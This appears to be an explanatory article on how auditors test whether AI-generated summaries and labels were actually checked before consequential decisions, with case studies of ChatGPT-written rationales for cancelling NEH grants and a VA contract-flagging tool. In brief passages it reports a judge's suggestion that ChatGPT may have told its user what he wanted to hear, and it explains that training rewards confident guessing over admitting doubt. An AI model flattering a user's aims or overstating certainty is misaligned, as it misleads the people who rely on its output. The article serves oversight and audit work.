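# Unverified AI output behind consequential decisions: signs of weakness and how assessors test for them

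## What it means for unchecked AI output to drive a decision

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, labels, scores or analyses in response to an instruction. Many organisations now use this output in their daily work, and some of it feeds consequential decisions, those that materially affect someone's safety, rights, money, health or liberty. A caseworker may read a summary instead of a forty-page file, or a program may sort contracts by a label that nobody looks at. Unchecked output drives a decision when a different output would have led to a different decision, and nobody who could have corrected the output compared it with the material it was based on. Assessors (here, auditors, inspectors, regulators and internal reviewers) have to work out afterwards whether that happened.

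Surveys show only indirectly how common this is. Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey of Melbourne Business School, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page, 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work. TechInformed puts the share who relied on AI output without checking its accuracy at 66%, and Euronews (2025) puts the share who had hidden their AI use at 57%. *AI at Work, Quantified* describes a Gallup poll in which half of all US workers used AI at work at least a few times a year. Resume Now, a company that sells an AI résumé builder, asked over 1,000 employed US adults about checking AI output. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports that 35% rarely or only occasionally reviewed output before using it, and that 15% had used AI without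 telling their manager.

The two figures for concealment, 57% and 15%, are so far apart that the wording of the question probably affected the answers a good deal. Respondents were also reporting their own habits at work in general, so someone who pastes an unchecked paragraph into a newsletter counts the same as someone who pastes one into a benefits file. The surveys make unchecked use plausible in any office, but an assessor still has to find out whether it happens in the office being assessed.

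### The decision chain

Take a housing association that uses a language model to handle repair requests. A tenant emails about a broken boiler, and some days later a contractor turns up. Between the two runs a decision chain:

source → prompt → generated output → review → decision → action

The email is the source. The prompt is an instruction, written months ago by someone at the association, to summarise the request in two sentences and label it urgent or routine. The model's summary and label are the generated output. The review is a repairs officer looking over that output, and the decision is the officer's choice between a same-day visit and a ten-day slot. The contractor's visit is the action.

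AI output can drive a decision directly, as when the scheduling software reads the label "routine" and books the ten-day slot with no officer involved. It can also do so through a person, as when the officer reads the summary, believes it and books the same slot by hand. Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre covers both routes. It recommends that organisations stop model responses from triggering payments, emails or system changes without checks, and that they encourage staff to open the original document rather than trust a summary alone.

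Unchecked output can drive a decision even when a person formally makes it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision is in effect automated if an officer accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system is deciding by itself. Its examples are mostly scores and categories, many of them from software older than generative AI. A summary arguably has more influence than a score, because it also determines which facts the officer sees.

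### Fabrication, omission and overstated certainty

Suppose the tenant wrote this:

> The boiler has been off since Monday and the flat is at 13 degrees.
> The engineer thinks a valve may have gone but hasn't opened the casing yet.
> My son has asthma and the cold sets it off.

Each of the summaries below contains one fault.

| Fault | Summary | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: content with no support in the source or the world | Boiler off since Monday, flat at 13 degrees, engineer suspects a valve. Son has asthma; family is using electric heaters. | The tenant never mentioned heaters. |
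| Omission: information that the decision needed, present in the source and missing from the output | Boiler off since Monday, flat at 13 degrees. Engineer suspects a valve but has not opened the casing. | The son's asthma has gone. Everything that remains is true. |
| Overstated certainty: output that presents as settled what the source treats as doubtful, partial or conditional | Boiler off since Monday because of a failed valve, flat at 13 degrees. Son has asthma, which cold triggers. | The engineer's guess has become a diagnosis. |

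The invented heaters make the case look less urgent, and leaving out the asthma makes it look routine. The mention of a failed valve may lead a contractor to bring one spare part and not plan to look further. Fabrication is usually called hallucination, though writers often use that word for other errors too.

People make these mistakes too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from public research collections with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. One note recorded "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis. So a fault in generated output doesn't by itself show that people did the work better. It shows that the output needed checking, and the assessor's job is to find out whether it was checked.

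### Why fluent text gives no warning

A language model first learns from a very large body of writing which text is likely. Spelling follows patterns that the model learns well, but a stranger's birthday follows none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, work out that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model at this first stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models also learn grammar and tone well, whatever facts a sentence carries, so a false sentence comes out as polished as a true one.

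Later training could teach models to admit doubt, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average, which is more than the 0 for abstaining, however small *p* is. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score 2*p* − 1 on average and would beat abstaining only when *p* was above one half. Kalai and colleagues want the designers of the main tests to stop penalising abstention. In May 2025 they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

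Human preferences also contribute to weaknesses in AI output, most directly to overstated certainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and the training then rewards confidence.

These accounts better fit a model that answers from memory than one that summarises an email it has been given. Omission probably has a simpler explanation, since every summary leaves something out. A two-sentence limit forces the model to choose what to keep, and the association didn't state in its prompt that health conditions affect priority. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, but the proof doesn't give a hallucination rate for any particular task. A model might still summarise boiler emails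 almost perfectly, so an assessor has to measure how well it does.

### Why omissions are the hardest to see

An officer who reads about electric heaters can question that detail, but nothing in the summary that omits the asthma prompts a question, and the officer has nothing to compare it with. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) describes the general problem that missing information leaves no text to inspect, and a summary can be fully supported by its source while omitting a condition or quantity that mattered.

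Automated checks also often miss omissions. Developers often check output with an "LLM judge", a second model that reads the source and the output and flags problems. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single fact and measured how often a judge scored the flawed version lower. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing, where 0.5 is chance. Rewording the instructions helped little. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped more, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

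Human reviewers may be better at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so missing them may be a weakness of machine judges more than of reviewing in general. But a person can notice an omission only by knowing what should be there, and the repairs officer who sees only the summary is in a worse position than the machine judge, which had the transcript.

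The detection methods that show some promise all begin with the source. Karkehabadi and colleagues replace one fact in it with a plausible alternative and measure how much less probable the same summary becomes. If the summary never contained the fact, its probability should hardly change. This method separated complete summaries from incomplete ones with a score of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the score fell to around 0.6 once they allowed for mere changes of wording. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, add that a detector has to identify which facts matter, and they trained theirs to do this on hospital summaries that clinicians wrote before language models came into wide use. An assessor can work in the same order by hand, reading the email, writing down what the priority depends on (how cold, for how long, who lives there), and only then opening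 the summary.

### Real review and nominal review

For a review to be meaningful, the reviewer must be able to change the result, which requires source material, time, competence and authority. The repairs officer needs the tenant's email as well as the summary, enough time to read it, enough knowledge to see why asthma matters in a cold flat, and the power to move the case to a same-day visit. Lists of these conditions vary, and so do legal definitions of human involvement. The law firm DLA Piper includes independence, and the EDPS includes "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer is actually trying to prevent harm.

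Nominal review is a human step that exists on paper but could not, or in practice does not, change the result. Poland's public employment service had such a step between 2014 and 2019, when it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers officially supervised the system and could override it. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had excessive workloads and too little training, and the system presented its results in a way that was hard to judge against the individual case. Some local managers discouraged overrides or banned them.

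Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, is harder to classify. The EDPS says staff could in theory override the system and understood enough to do so, but management set targets for the number of notices. This could count as a lack of time or of authority, since reviewers have less of both when careful work puts them behind target. Either way, an assessor who asked only what reviewers were allowed to do, and not what their managers rewarded, would have missed the problem.

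Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and give less weight to contrary evidence, can weaken a review even when all the conditions hold. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes it as over-reliance on automated recommendations. It can occur without carelessness, and trials have found it in experienced professionals.

### From indicator to evidence

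"A human is in the loop" is a claim about a control, and financial auditors have long dealt with such claims. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, warned in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that checking for a sign-off gives "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works. Auditors have to test the review directly and can't infer that it works from a lack of detected errors. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ) told auditors in *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013) to look at the reviewer's competence and authority, the information the reviewer used, and the steps taken when something looked wrong. These cover most of the conditions listed above.

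The warning about absent errors applies fairly strongly to AI output. A housing association might truthfully say that it has had no complaints about its AI summaries, but a tenant who waited ten days for a boiler repair never saw the summary and wouldn't know to complain about it.

An assessor usually starts with an indicator of weakness, an observable fact suggesting that checking is absent or ineffective. For example, the log might record officers approving summaries after six seconds, when the emails take a minute to read. This is suspicious but does not prove a weakness, because the officers may have read the emails beforehand. The assessor then runs a test to get evidence that confirms the weakness or rules it out.

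An external audit that the EDPS cites found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Officers who accepted recommendations without checking them could produce that figure, but so could officers who checked every case perfectly, if the algorithm were right 95% of the time. How officers behave when the recommendation is wrong would distinguish the two.

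A seeded-error test creates that situation on purpose. The assessor puts known errors into output awaiting review, and the catch rate is the share that reviewers find and correct. If the assessor removes a fact from each of 20 summaries and officers repair 5 of them, the catch rate is 25%. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, by Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, proposes much the same exercise. Similarly, X-ray security screening software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists regular injected anomalies as a sign of working oversight, provided that they don't affect the people whose cases are under review.

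Under the PCAOB's current evidence standard, *AS 1105*, auditors can't conclude that a control works just from asking staff questions, and evidence they obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) likewise ranks direct inspection and observation above indirect evidence in the *Requirements* for government audits. For the review of generated output, these rules suggest roughly the following order, from weakest to strongest.

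| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Policy documents | Someone intended a review to happen | Staff may never have followed the policy |
| Interviews | How staff describe their work, and where to look next | People forget, guess, or protect themselves |
| System logs | Who opened, edited or approved an output, and when | An open document may be an unread one |
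| Case files, with source, output and decision together | Whether a fault got through to a decision | The file may not show what the reviewer considered |
| Observed tests | Whether reviewers catch errors that the assessor knows about | People take more care when they know that someone is watching |

Policies rank at the bottom, even though auditors often trust documents above conversation, because a policy is good evidence only of what its author meant to happen, and that is rarely in dispute. *AS 1105* raises the weakness in the last row as a limitation of observation. This is a reason to run seeded errors through the ordinary workload without announcing the day, with someone ready to pull the altered cases before anyone acts on them.

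Interviews can reveal AI use that the association's own logs don't record, such as an officer pasting tenants' emails into a private chatbot. Graduate School USA's *The Different Types of Evidence in Auditing and Legal Contexts* rates testimony as generally the least reliable evidence for establishing facts, but notes that it may be the only source of certain information. The GAO considers testimony more reliable when people can speak freely, and more than half of employees in the Melbourne survey admitted hiding their use of AI, so it would be better for the assessor to interview the officer without the manager present.

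## The cancelled US humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholars, writers, museums and archives. In the first three days of April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grantees received notices cancelling their grants, which were worth over $100 million in total. The notices bore the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. But staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Executive Office of the President, had drawn up the lists of grants to cancel, and many of the reasons in those lists came from ChatGPT.

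Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual grantees sued. On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in their favour in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. The case is useful to assessors because its evidence includes prompts, spreadsheets, emails and sworn testimony about the same decisions, and some of it conflicts.

### From staff ratings to cancellation notices

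In January 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against federal spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff then rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as low, medium, high or not applicable ("N/A") for its connection with those subjects, but did not cancel any at this stage.

Two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Neither had worked in government or administered grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet of 1,295 "Biden Grants", with a note that about $322 million in remaining funds could "presumably be clawed back". NEH sent the two men its staff's ratings the next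 day.

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked N/A. He entered each grant's short spreadsheet description into ChatGPT with a fixed prompt that began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" In the prompt, he requested a factual answer of under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and then a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI, and he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. He copied the answers word for word into new spreadsheets under the heading "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings, and sent the lists to McDonald. The notices went out about three weeks after the first meeting.

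The chain looked like this:

grant application → short description → ChatGPT answer → "DEI rationale" → cancellation list → notice

When a lawyer asked Cavanaugh whether he and Fox, both of DOGE, had looked at the grant applications or other outside sources, he answered, "We did not."

The cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. McMahon counts 1,057 cancelled grants that DOGE had marked as DEI, but that figure combines staff ratings with ChatGPT's answers. The ruling contains no separate count of the grants that ChatGPT flagged. It cites the spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers, whose description column has 1,162 rows, but some of those answers were "No".

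### What ChatGPT got wrong

These three grants all received a "Yes".

| Grant | What the money was for | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|---|
| *How the City Became Plastic* | A history of how the plastics industry got US cities to rewrite their building and waste codes | The industry swayed officials, "impacting waste management and infrastructure codes", followed by the tag "#DEI" |
| Laws of classical Rome | A free scholarly edition of all surviving inscribed legislation | The project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
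| Boston Symphony Orchestra | Digitising fragile recordings of Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Preserving old recordings promotes DEI "by sharing valuable cultural heritage" |

The plastics answer fairly summarizes the description in one line but ends with an unsupported label. It contains no invented facts, so a reviewer who checked only for fabrication would have accepted it.

The prompt probably caused much of the trouble. Almost any humanities project relates "at all" to culture or identity, and nobody had told ChatGPT what counted as DEI. The yes-or-no format also made overstated certainty hard to avoid, because it left little room for a faint or doubtful connection. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may also have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is possible, though ChatGPT did sometimes answer "No".

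An assessor who has the prompt and the descriptions can test these explanations by rerunning a sample with a definition of DEI added, or by asking whether each project is unrelated to DEI. If many classifications change, the original ones depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The model will have changed since March 2025, so the results would be only a rough guide to what happened then.

A more accurate classifier wouldn't have made the process lawful. ChatGPT also answered "Yes" for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, and Fox testified that this label was correct because the film was about "marginalized female voices during the Holocaust". Judge McMahon treated that testimony as evidence of discrimination and also compared two projects about veterans. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for discussions of Chinese American veterans' service and "No" for a programme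 in which West Texas veterans would read war literature. Both answers are defensible readings of "DEI", and the difference between them is the race of the veterans. An assessor who measured only the labels' error rate would have missed the larger fault, which was what DOGE used the labels for.

### Who could change the result

The government argued that McDonald made the decisions, and this position has some support. Congress gave the chairman, not DOGE, authority over NEH's grants. McDonald allowed DOGE to put his name on the notices, and he testified that he "was the final decider". He also shared the general aim, saying he understood the plan was to start with a clean slate after the Biden years.

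McDonald's emails from the time suggest that he did not have the final say. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that DOGE should let funding continue where a rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected the recommendation. Adam Wolfson, another senior NEH official, found the email "hard to reconcile" with the idea that McDonald had the final say.

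Fox had also pressured McDonald. On 31 March he wrote that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and asked McDonald to say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

McDonald wasn't in a good position to judge the lists. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had produced the rationales, and he testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. When lawyers showed him examples of the rationales, he disagreed with several. One grant would have paid for a way to digitise a medical history library's flap books, which have movable paper parts. ChatGPT had linked it to "inclusivity in digitization efforts", and McDonald said that this "mischaracterizes the grant". He also couldn't explain why DOGE had kept an encyclopedia project on revolutionary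 Virginia while cancelling others.

Fox sent the notices from an email account outside NEH. McDonald said he had not typed the "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom and presumed that DOGE staff had. Judge McMahon called McDonald's name a "fig leaf" and concluded that DOGE had made the decisions. The judge found that the documents contradicted McDonald's testimony so clearly that no factual dispute was left for a trial.

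An assessor can turn this reasoning into an authority test, which consists of four questions about each person who supposedly reviewed the output.

| Question | Fox and Cavanaugh | McDonald |
|---|---|---|
| Could they change the result? | Yes | On paper only |
| What did they know about the output? | Fox wrote the prompt | Nobody told him that ChatGPT was involved |
| How often did they change it? | No known case of sparing a grant because a rationale was wrong | He asked for exceptions and DOGE refused |
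| Did they open the source? | No, only the short descriptions | He worked from the lists; the ruling describes no check of the applications |

Neither column describes a real review. Peer reviewers and NEH staff had assessed the applications when the agency first awarded the grants, but they had no control over the final lists. The agency's chief information officer told one grantee that NEH staff "didn't realize it was happening". Those with the power to cancel the projects were not the people who knew them, and nothing in the process brought the two groups together.

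The low rate of changes is easier to interpret here than for the Spanish police officers using VioGén, because the spreadsheets contain labels that are plainly wrong. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant that he had kept after reviewing it and disagreeing with ChatGPT. Their failure to name one is much stronger evidence that the answers went unchecked than the low rate of changes alone.

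The assessor should also count the changes that took effect, not the objections raised. If NEH had filed McDonald's email of 1 April as proof of review, it would have looked like the work of an attentive reviewer, because it made specific criticisms and asked for exceptions. An assessor would have to check the final lists to see that his objections had no effect.

The same test works in a housing association. The assessor asks for the last ten urgency labels that repairs officers disputed and checks which visit each tenant got. If officers have never disputed a label, the assessor can plant some wrong ones in a seeded-error test.

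Some indicators of weakness would have justified a closer look at NEH even before anyone read the emails:

- The official who signed the decisions didn't know that a model had helped to produce them.
- The prompt depended on a term that nobody had defined.
- Generated reasons appeared word for word in the decision file.
- Fox used the model to find more grants to cancel, and nobody used it to find grants that staff had flagged by mistake.
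- The notices came from an account outside the responsible agency.
- The number of cancellations was far out of line with the past. In roughly two decades at NEH, Wolfson could recall only a couple.

### Cause or justification

Different answers from ChatGPT probably wouldn't have saved most of the NEH grants. DOGE cancelled about 1,477 of roughly 1,517, or 97%. Cavanaugh had written about clawing back the Biden-era money before NEH sent the ratings that Fox used to pick grants for ChatGPT. According to Wolfson, the two men also made clear that they wanted to cancel any grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not the grants related to DEI.

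The court's figures allow a rough check. If 1,057 of the 1,477 cancelled grants carried a DEI mark, about 420 did not. Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI couldn't be on the list to keep, so the 40 or so survivors should all have been unmarked as well. That makes about 460 unmarked grants, of which DOGE cancelled 420:

- marked as DEI: 1,057 of 1,057 cancelled (100%)
- not marked as DEI: about 420 of 460 cancelled (91%)

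If the marked grants would otherwise have been cancelled at the same rate as the unmarked ones, the mark raised the chance of cancellation by about nine percentage points. NEH staff made some of the marks, so ChatGPT's contribution was probably smaller. The assumption of equal rates could be wrong, because DOGE might have spared more grants if it had found fewer reasons to cancel them, and McDonald might have resisted harder if the spreadsheet had been blank.

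McMahon takes a stronger view of the DEI label, finding that DOGE cancelled the 1,057 grants "on that basis and that basis alone". The testimony of Fox and Cavanaugh is good evidence for this, and the government didn't dispute that it had cancelled grants for their perceived relation to DEI. Yet McMahon also found that DOGE had flagged the grants uniformly because they dated from the Biden administration. Both findings can stand in law, because the government may not cancel a grant on either ground. But they compete as explanations of why a particular grant was cancelled, since if its date was enough, the DEI label wasn't needed.

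Most likely, the wish to cancel nearly everything came first, and ChatGPT mostly supplied reasons for it. For a few grants, a "Yes" from ChatGPT may have removed a real chance of survival. It's hard to say how many without comparing its "Yes" and "No" answers with the final lists, grant by grant.

AI output that serves only to justify a decision after the fact is still a problem for an assessor, because it can make one sweeping decision look like a thousand separate judgements, each with its own explanation. The assessor can check whether the decision appears in emails from before the output existed. They can also check how often a grant was cancelled despite a "No" answer. If grants with a "No" were usually cancelled anyway, the answers had little effect on the decisions. McDonald's email suggests there were such cases, since he asked DOGE to spare grants whose own rationales failed to show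 a DEI connection.

Assessors can also compare the reasons given to different audiences, since differences suggest that people chose the reasons to suit the occasion. In at least one version of the notice to grantees, DOGE did not mention DEI. It told them that their projects no longer fitted the agency's priorities and that NEH was redirecting money to the President's agenda. In a post on X in May 2025, DOGE announced that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes".

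### What the court did and did not hold

McMahon held that the mass termination violated the First Amendment, because DOGE had chosen which grants to cancel based on their perceived viewpoint and their association with the previous administration. It also violated the Fifth Amendment's equal protection guarantee, because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and similar traits as criteria. DOGE had also acted without legal authority, since Congress had given it no power over NEH's grants. The judge ordered the government to rescind the notices and inform every affected grantee, but did not order it to pay the money.

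The government had also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". Fox had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. When the government adopts AI-generated classifications as part of an official action, they count as its own for constitutional purposes.

The judge's analysis relied on DOGE having acted on the DEI labels, whether or not they were correct. The court did not hold that the wrong labels made the cancellations unlawful. It also did not forbid agencies to use AI on grants or set a minimum accuracy or standard of human review, which is a matter for other laws. Citing the case as a ruling that unchecked AI output is illegal would therefore overstate it.

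The plaintiffs' claims under the Administrative Procedure Act bore more directly on careless use of AI. The Act lets courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", which can include decisions made without considering the relevant evidence. McMahon did not decide those claims. Recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether a district court could hear them, and the plaintiffs had already won the same relief on other grounds.

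The ruling may not be final. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit is considering whether the terminations violated equal protection. A separate appeal, which the plaintiffs filed in August 2025, concerned an earlier order on the government's motion to dismiss.

### The records that settled it

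The government at first produced 27 documents, all from NEH, and presented them as the complete record. They didn't show the criteria for choosing grants or who had applied them, and they contained no trace of generative AI. In December 2025 the court ordered a fuller search, and the government then handed over about 3,700 more documents. An assessor who had accepted the first 27 documents would have seen cancellation notices in the name of the right official and might have closed the case.

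| Record | What it established |
|---|---|
| The prompt and the spreadsheet of answers | What Fox asked, and that he gave ChatGPT only short descriptions |
| Successive versions of the lists | That Fox copied rationales word for word, and that DOGE added grants rated N/A just before the notices went out |
| Emails of 31 March and 1 April | That DOGE was pressing McDonald, and that he regarded the decision as theirs |
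| Drafts and sender accounts | That DOGE staff wrote and sent the notices |
| Sworn testimony | That McDonald didn't know about ChatGPT, and that Fox and Cavanaugh hadn't read the applications |

In this case, testimony was the best source for what did not happen, although it usually ranks low as evidence. People rarely write down that they didn't open a file. On the question of who decided, the court gave McDonald's email more weight than his later testimony about it. An assessor might reasonably use interviews to find out what reviewers never saw, and documents from the time to find out whose view prevailed.

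Some records are gone. Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a history of the case, describes the plaintiffs' complaint that officials used the messaging app Signal without preserving their messages. McDonald had set his messages to delete automatically within days. According to the plaintiffs, Cavanaugh used the app to send DOGE's leaders weekly "deletions scorecards" of cancelled grants. McMahon criticised these practices but imposed no penalty, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and hadn't shown that anyone meant to keep evidence from them. Most assessors can't compel testimony or order a second search, so they should ask for chat messages and AI account histories at the start.

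Much of the surviving evidence is public. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, has published the combined spreadsheet of grants "to cancel" and "to keep" as an exhibit, along with a video of McDonald's deposition on 30 January 2026.

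## The AI tool that sorted veterans' health contracts

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and pays private companies for services ranging from nursing-home care to internet connections. In 2025 it had about 76,000 contracts by its own count. That February President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia was a software engineer working for DOGE, the body behind the NEH cancellations. In March he wrote a program that used a language model to pick out VA contracts to cancel, which he labelled "munchable".

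ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, obtained the tool's code and the contracts the tool had flagged, and published its findings in June 2025. The code shows how the tool worked in more detail than most assessors get. Much less is known about what VA staff did with the results.

### Two passes over the first few pages

Lavingia had founded a small e-commerce company and had no experience of health care or government. He started on 17 March and finished a first version of the tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. Lavingia explains in *DOGE Days* that VA staff had previously reviewed a contract by finding the PDF, contacting whoever was responsible and working out whether the department needed it. His script extracted the text of each PDF, sent it to a model, and put the flagged contracts in a spreadsheet for review.

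The model handled each contract twice, following instructions that ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces:

1. **Extract the facts.** The model had to give the contract number, the supplier, a short description, the total value and several other details, and write "Not found" for anything missing.
2. **Judge the contract.** The model had to spare direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, and "necessary consultants" whose work VA staff couldn't take over. It had to flag anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" and any service that in-house employees could easily provide.

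Both passes used only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, or about 2,500 words according to ProPublica. A comment in the code says this kept the input within the model's length limit. OpenAI had models that accepted more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA had already signed a contract for.

For a contract of 12,000 words, the arithmetic is:

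- seen by the model: 2,500 ÷ 12,000 = 21%, or about a fifth
- never seen: 9,500 words

The model may have received less than a fifth of the text. At 2,500 words per 10,000 characters, each word gets four characters, including the space, but English prose usually needs about six. At that rate, the model received roughly 1,700 words, or 14%. The second pass didn't help because it started from the same opening pages as the first.

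Truncated input causes omissions that a better prompt can't fix. When a model summarises a whole email and drops the tenant's asthma, the fact was in its input. Lavingia's model never received most of a long contract, and its labels didn't show that any text was missing.

### What the tool got wrong

In one case the model's output had "not found" in every field but still labelled the contract munchable. The reasons given were a lack of evidence of "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support" and an assumption that the contract was for administrative services. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients and which were described in its text as "critical safety devices". The tool's instructions exempted maintenance of critical medical equipment, so that description alone should have kept the contract from being labelled munchable.

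The cut-off may not fully explain this case. A contract number and a supplier's name usually appear near the start, so the script may have failed to extract any readable text from the PDF, which can happen with scanned pages. Either way, the model treated missing information as a reason to cancel. A safer tool would have sent the contract to a person with the label "unable to judge".

Other errors came from the prompt. Lavingia didn't define "core medical/benefits", "necessary consultant" or DEI, and he gave the model no information about how the VA works or which contracts the law requires. The model flagged internet services for VA offices as too remote from patients. It also flagged many audit and compliance contracts, although the prompt listed those as exceptions. The two broadest criteria, distance from patient care and work that staff could do in-house, influenced the results most.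 ProPublica found that the model flagged more than 500 contracts because the prompt listed their services as easy to bring in-house.

The prompt included "clarifications based on past analysis errors", all of which told the model to flag more. Lavingia thought someone at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. These one-sided corrections are a useful sign of weakness for an assessor, because they suggest that the people tuning the tool looked for contracts it had missed but not for ones it had wrongly flagged.

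The most conspicuous errors were in the contract values the model extracted. It put about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, when some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the script had given the model an outdated version of the contract, and in others the model picked an irrelevant number from the page. These irrelevant numbers weren't strictly fabricated, so a reviewer who searched the contract for one would find it and might be reassured.

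In the published code, the second pass received the contract's opening text again, not the values from the first pass, so a wrong value probably didn't affect the label directly. It could still have influenced the people who read the list, since a $34 million contract looks like a much better target than a $35,000 one.

### Did staff check the list?

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. This doesn't show that the tool caused any of the cancellations.

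Lavingia and the VA both said that people had made the decisions. Lavingia told ProPublica that no contract ended "without human review", that VA staff later corrected the wrong values, and that he would never recommend running his code and acting on its output. ProPublica quotes the VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, as saying that the decisions were based on "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by the staff responsible for the contracts, senior leaders and contracting officials.

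This is plausible. Reviewing 2,000 contracts at half an hour each would take 1,000 hours, or one week for 25 people. But neither Lavingia nor the VA released records of the reviews, and VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Four kinds of evidence would help settle the question.

| Evidence | Would support the VA's account | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
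| Review records | Named reviewers gave reasons that draw on later pages of the contract | The reasons repeat the tool's own description |
| Time per contract | Reviewers had time to open and read the contract | Managers approved large batches within minutes |
| Reversal rate | Reviewers spared contracts that the tool had plainly mislabelled, such as the ceiling lifts | The VA cancelled mislabelled contracts about as often as correctly labelled ones |
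| Wrong extracted values | Staff corrected the value before the decision | The VA cancelled the contract with $34 million still in the file |

In the last row, a wrong value left in the file shows that nobody compared it with the contract or official records. But a reviewer might still have read the contract and cancelled it for a good reason unrelated to its value. The assessor should therefore look for many such files, especially ones where the decision mentions the savings.

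The tool wrote a description of each contract based on the contract's first pages. Staff who reviewed the spreadsheet without opening the contracts would have had even less information than the model was given.

### What Congress and the watchdogs found

In June 2025 Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, both members of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025), asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations. They wanted to know which of the contracts Lavingia identified had ended, and how far the VA's own experts had taken part. The inspector general reported in September 2026. According to Mordowanec's *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (2026), the VA had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions reviewed, worth about $1.1 billion. (A contract can include several actions, such as separate orders.) The other 1,775 were reinstated or never terminated.

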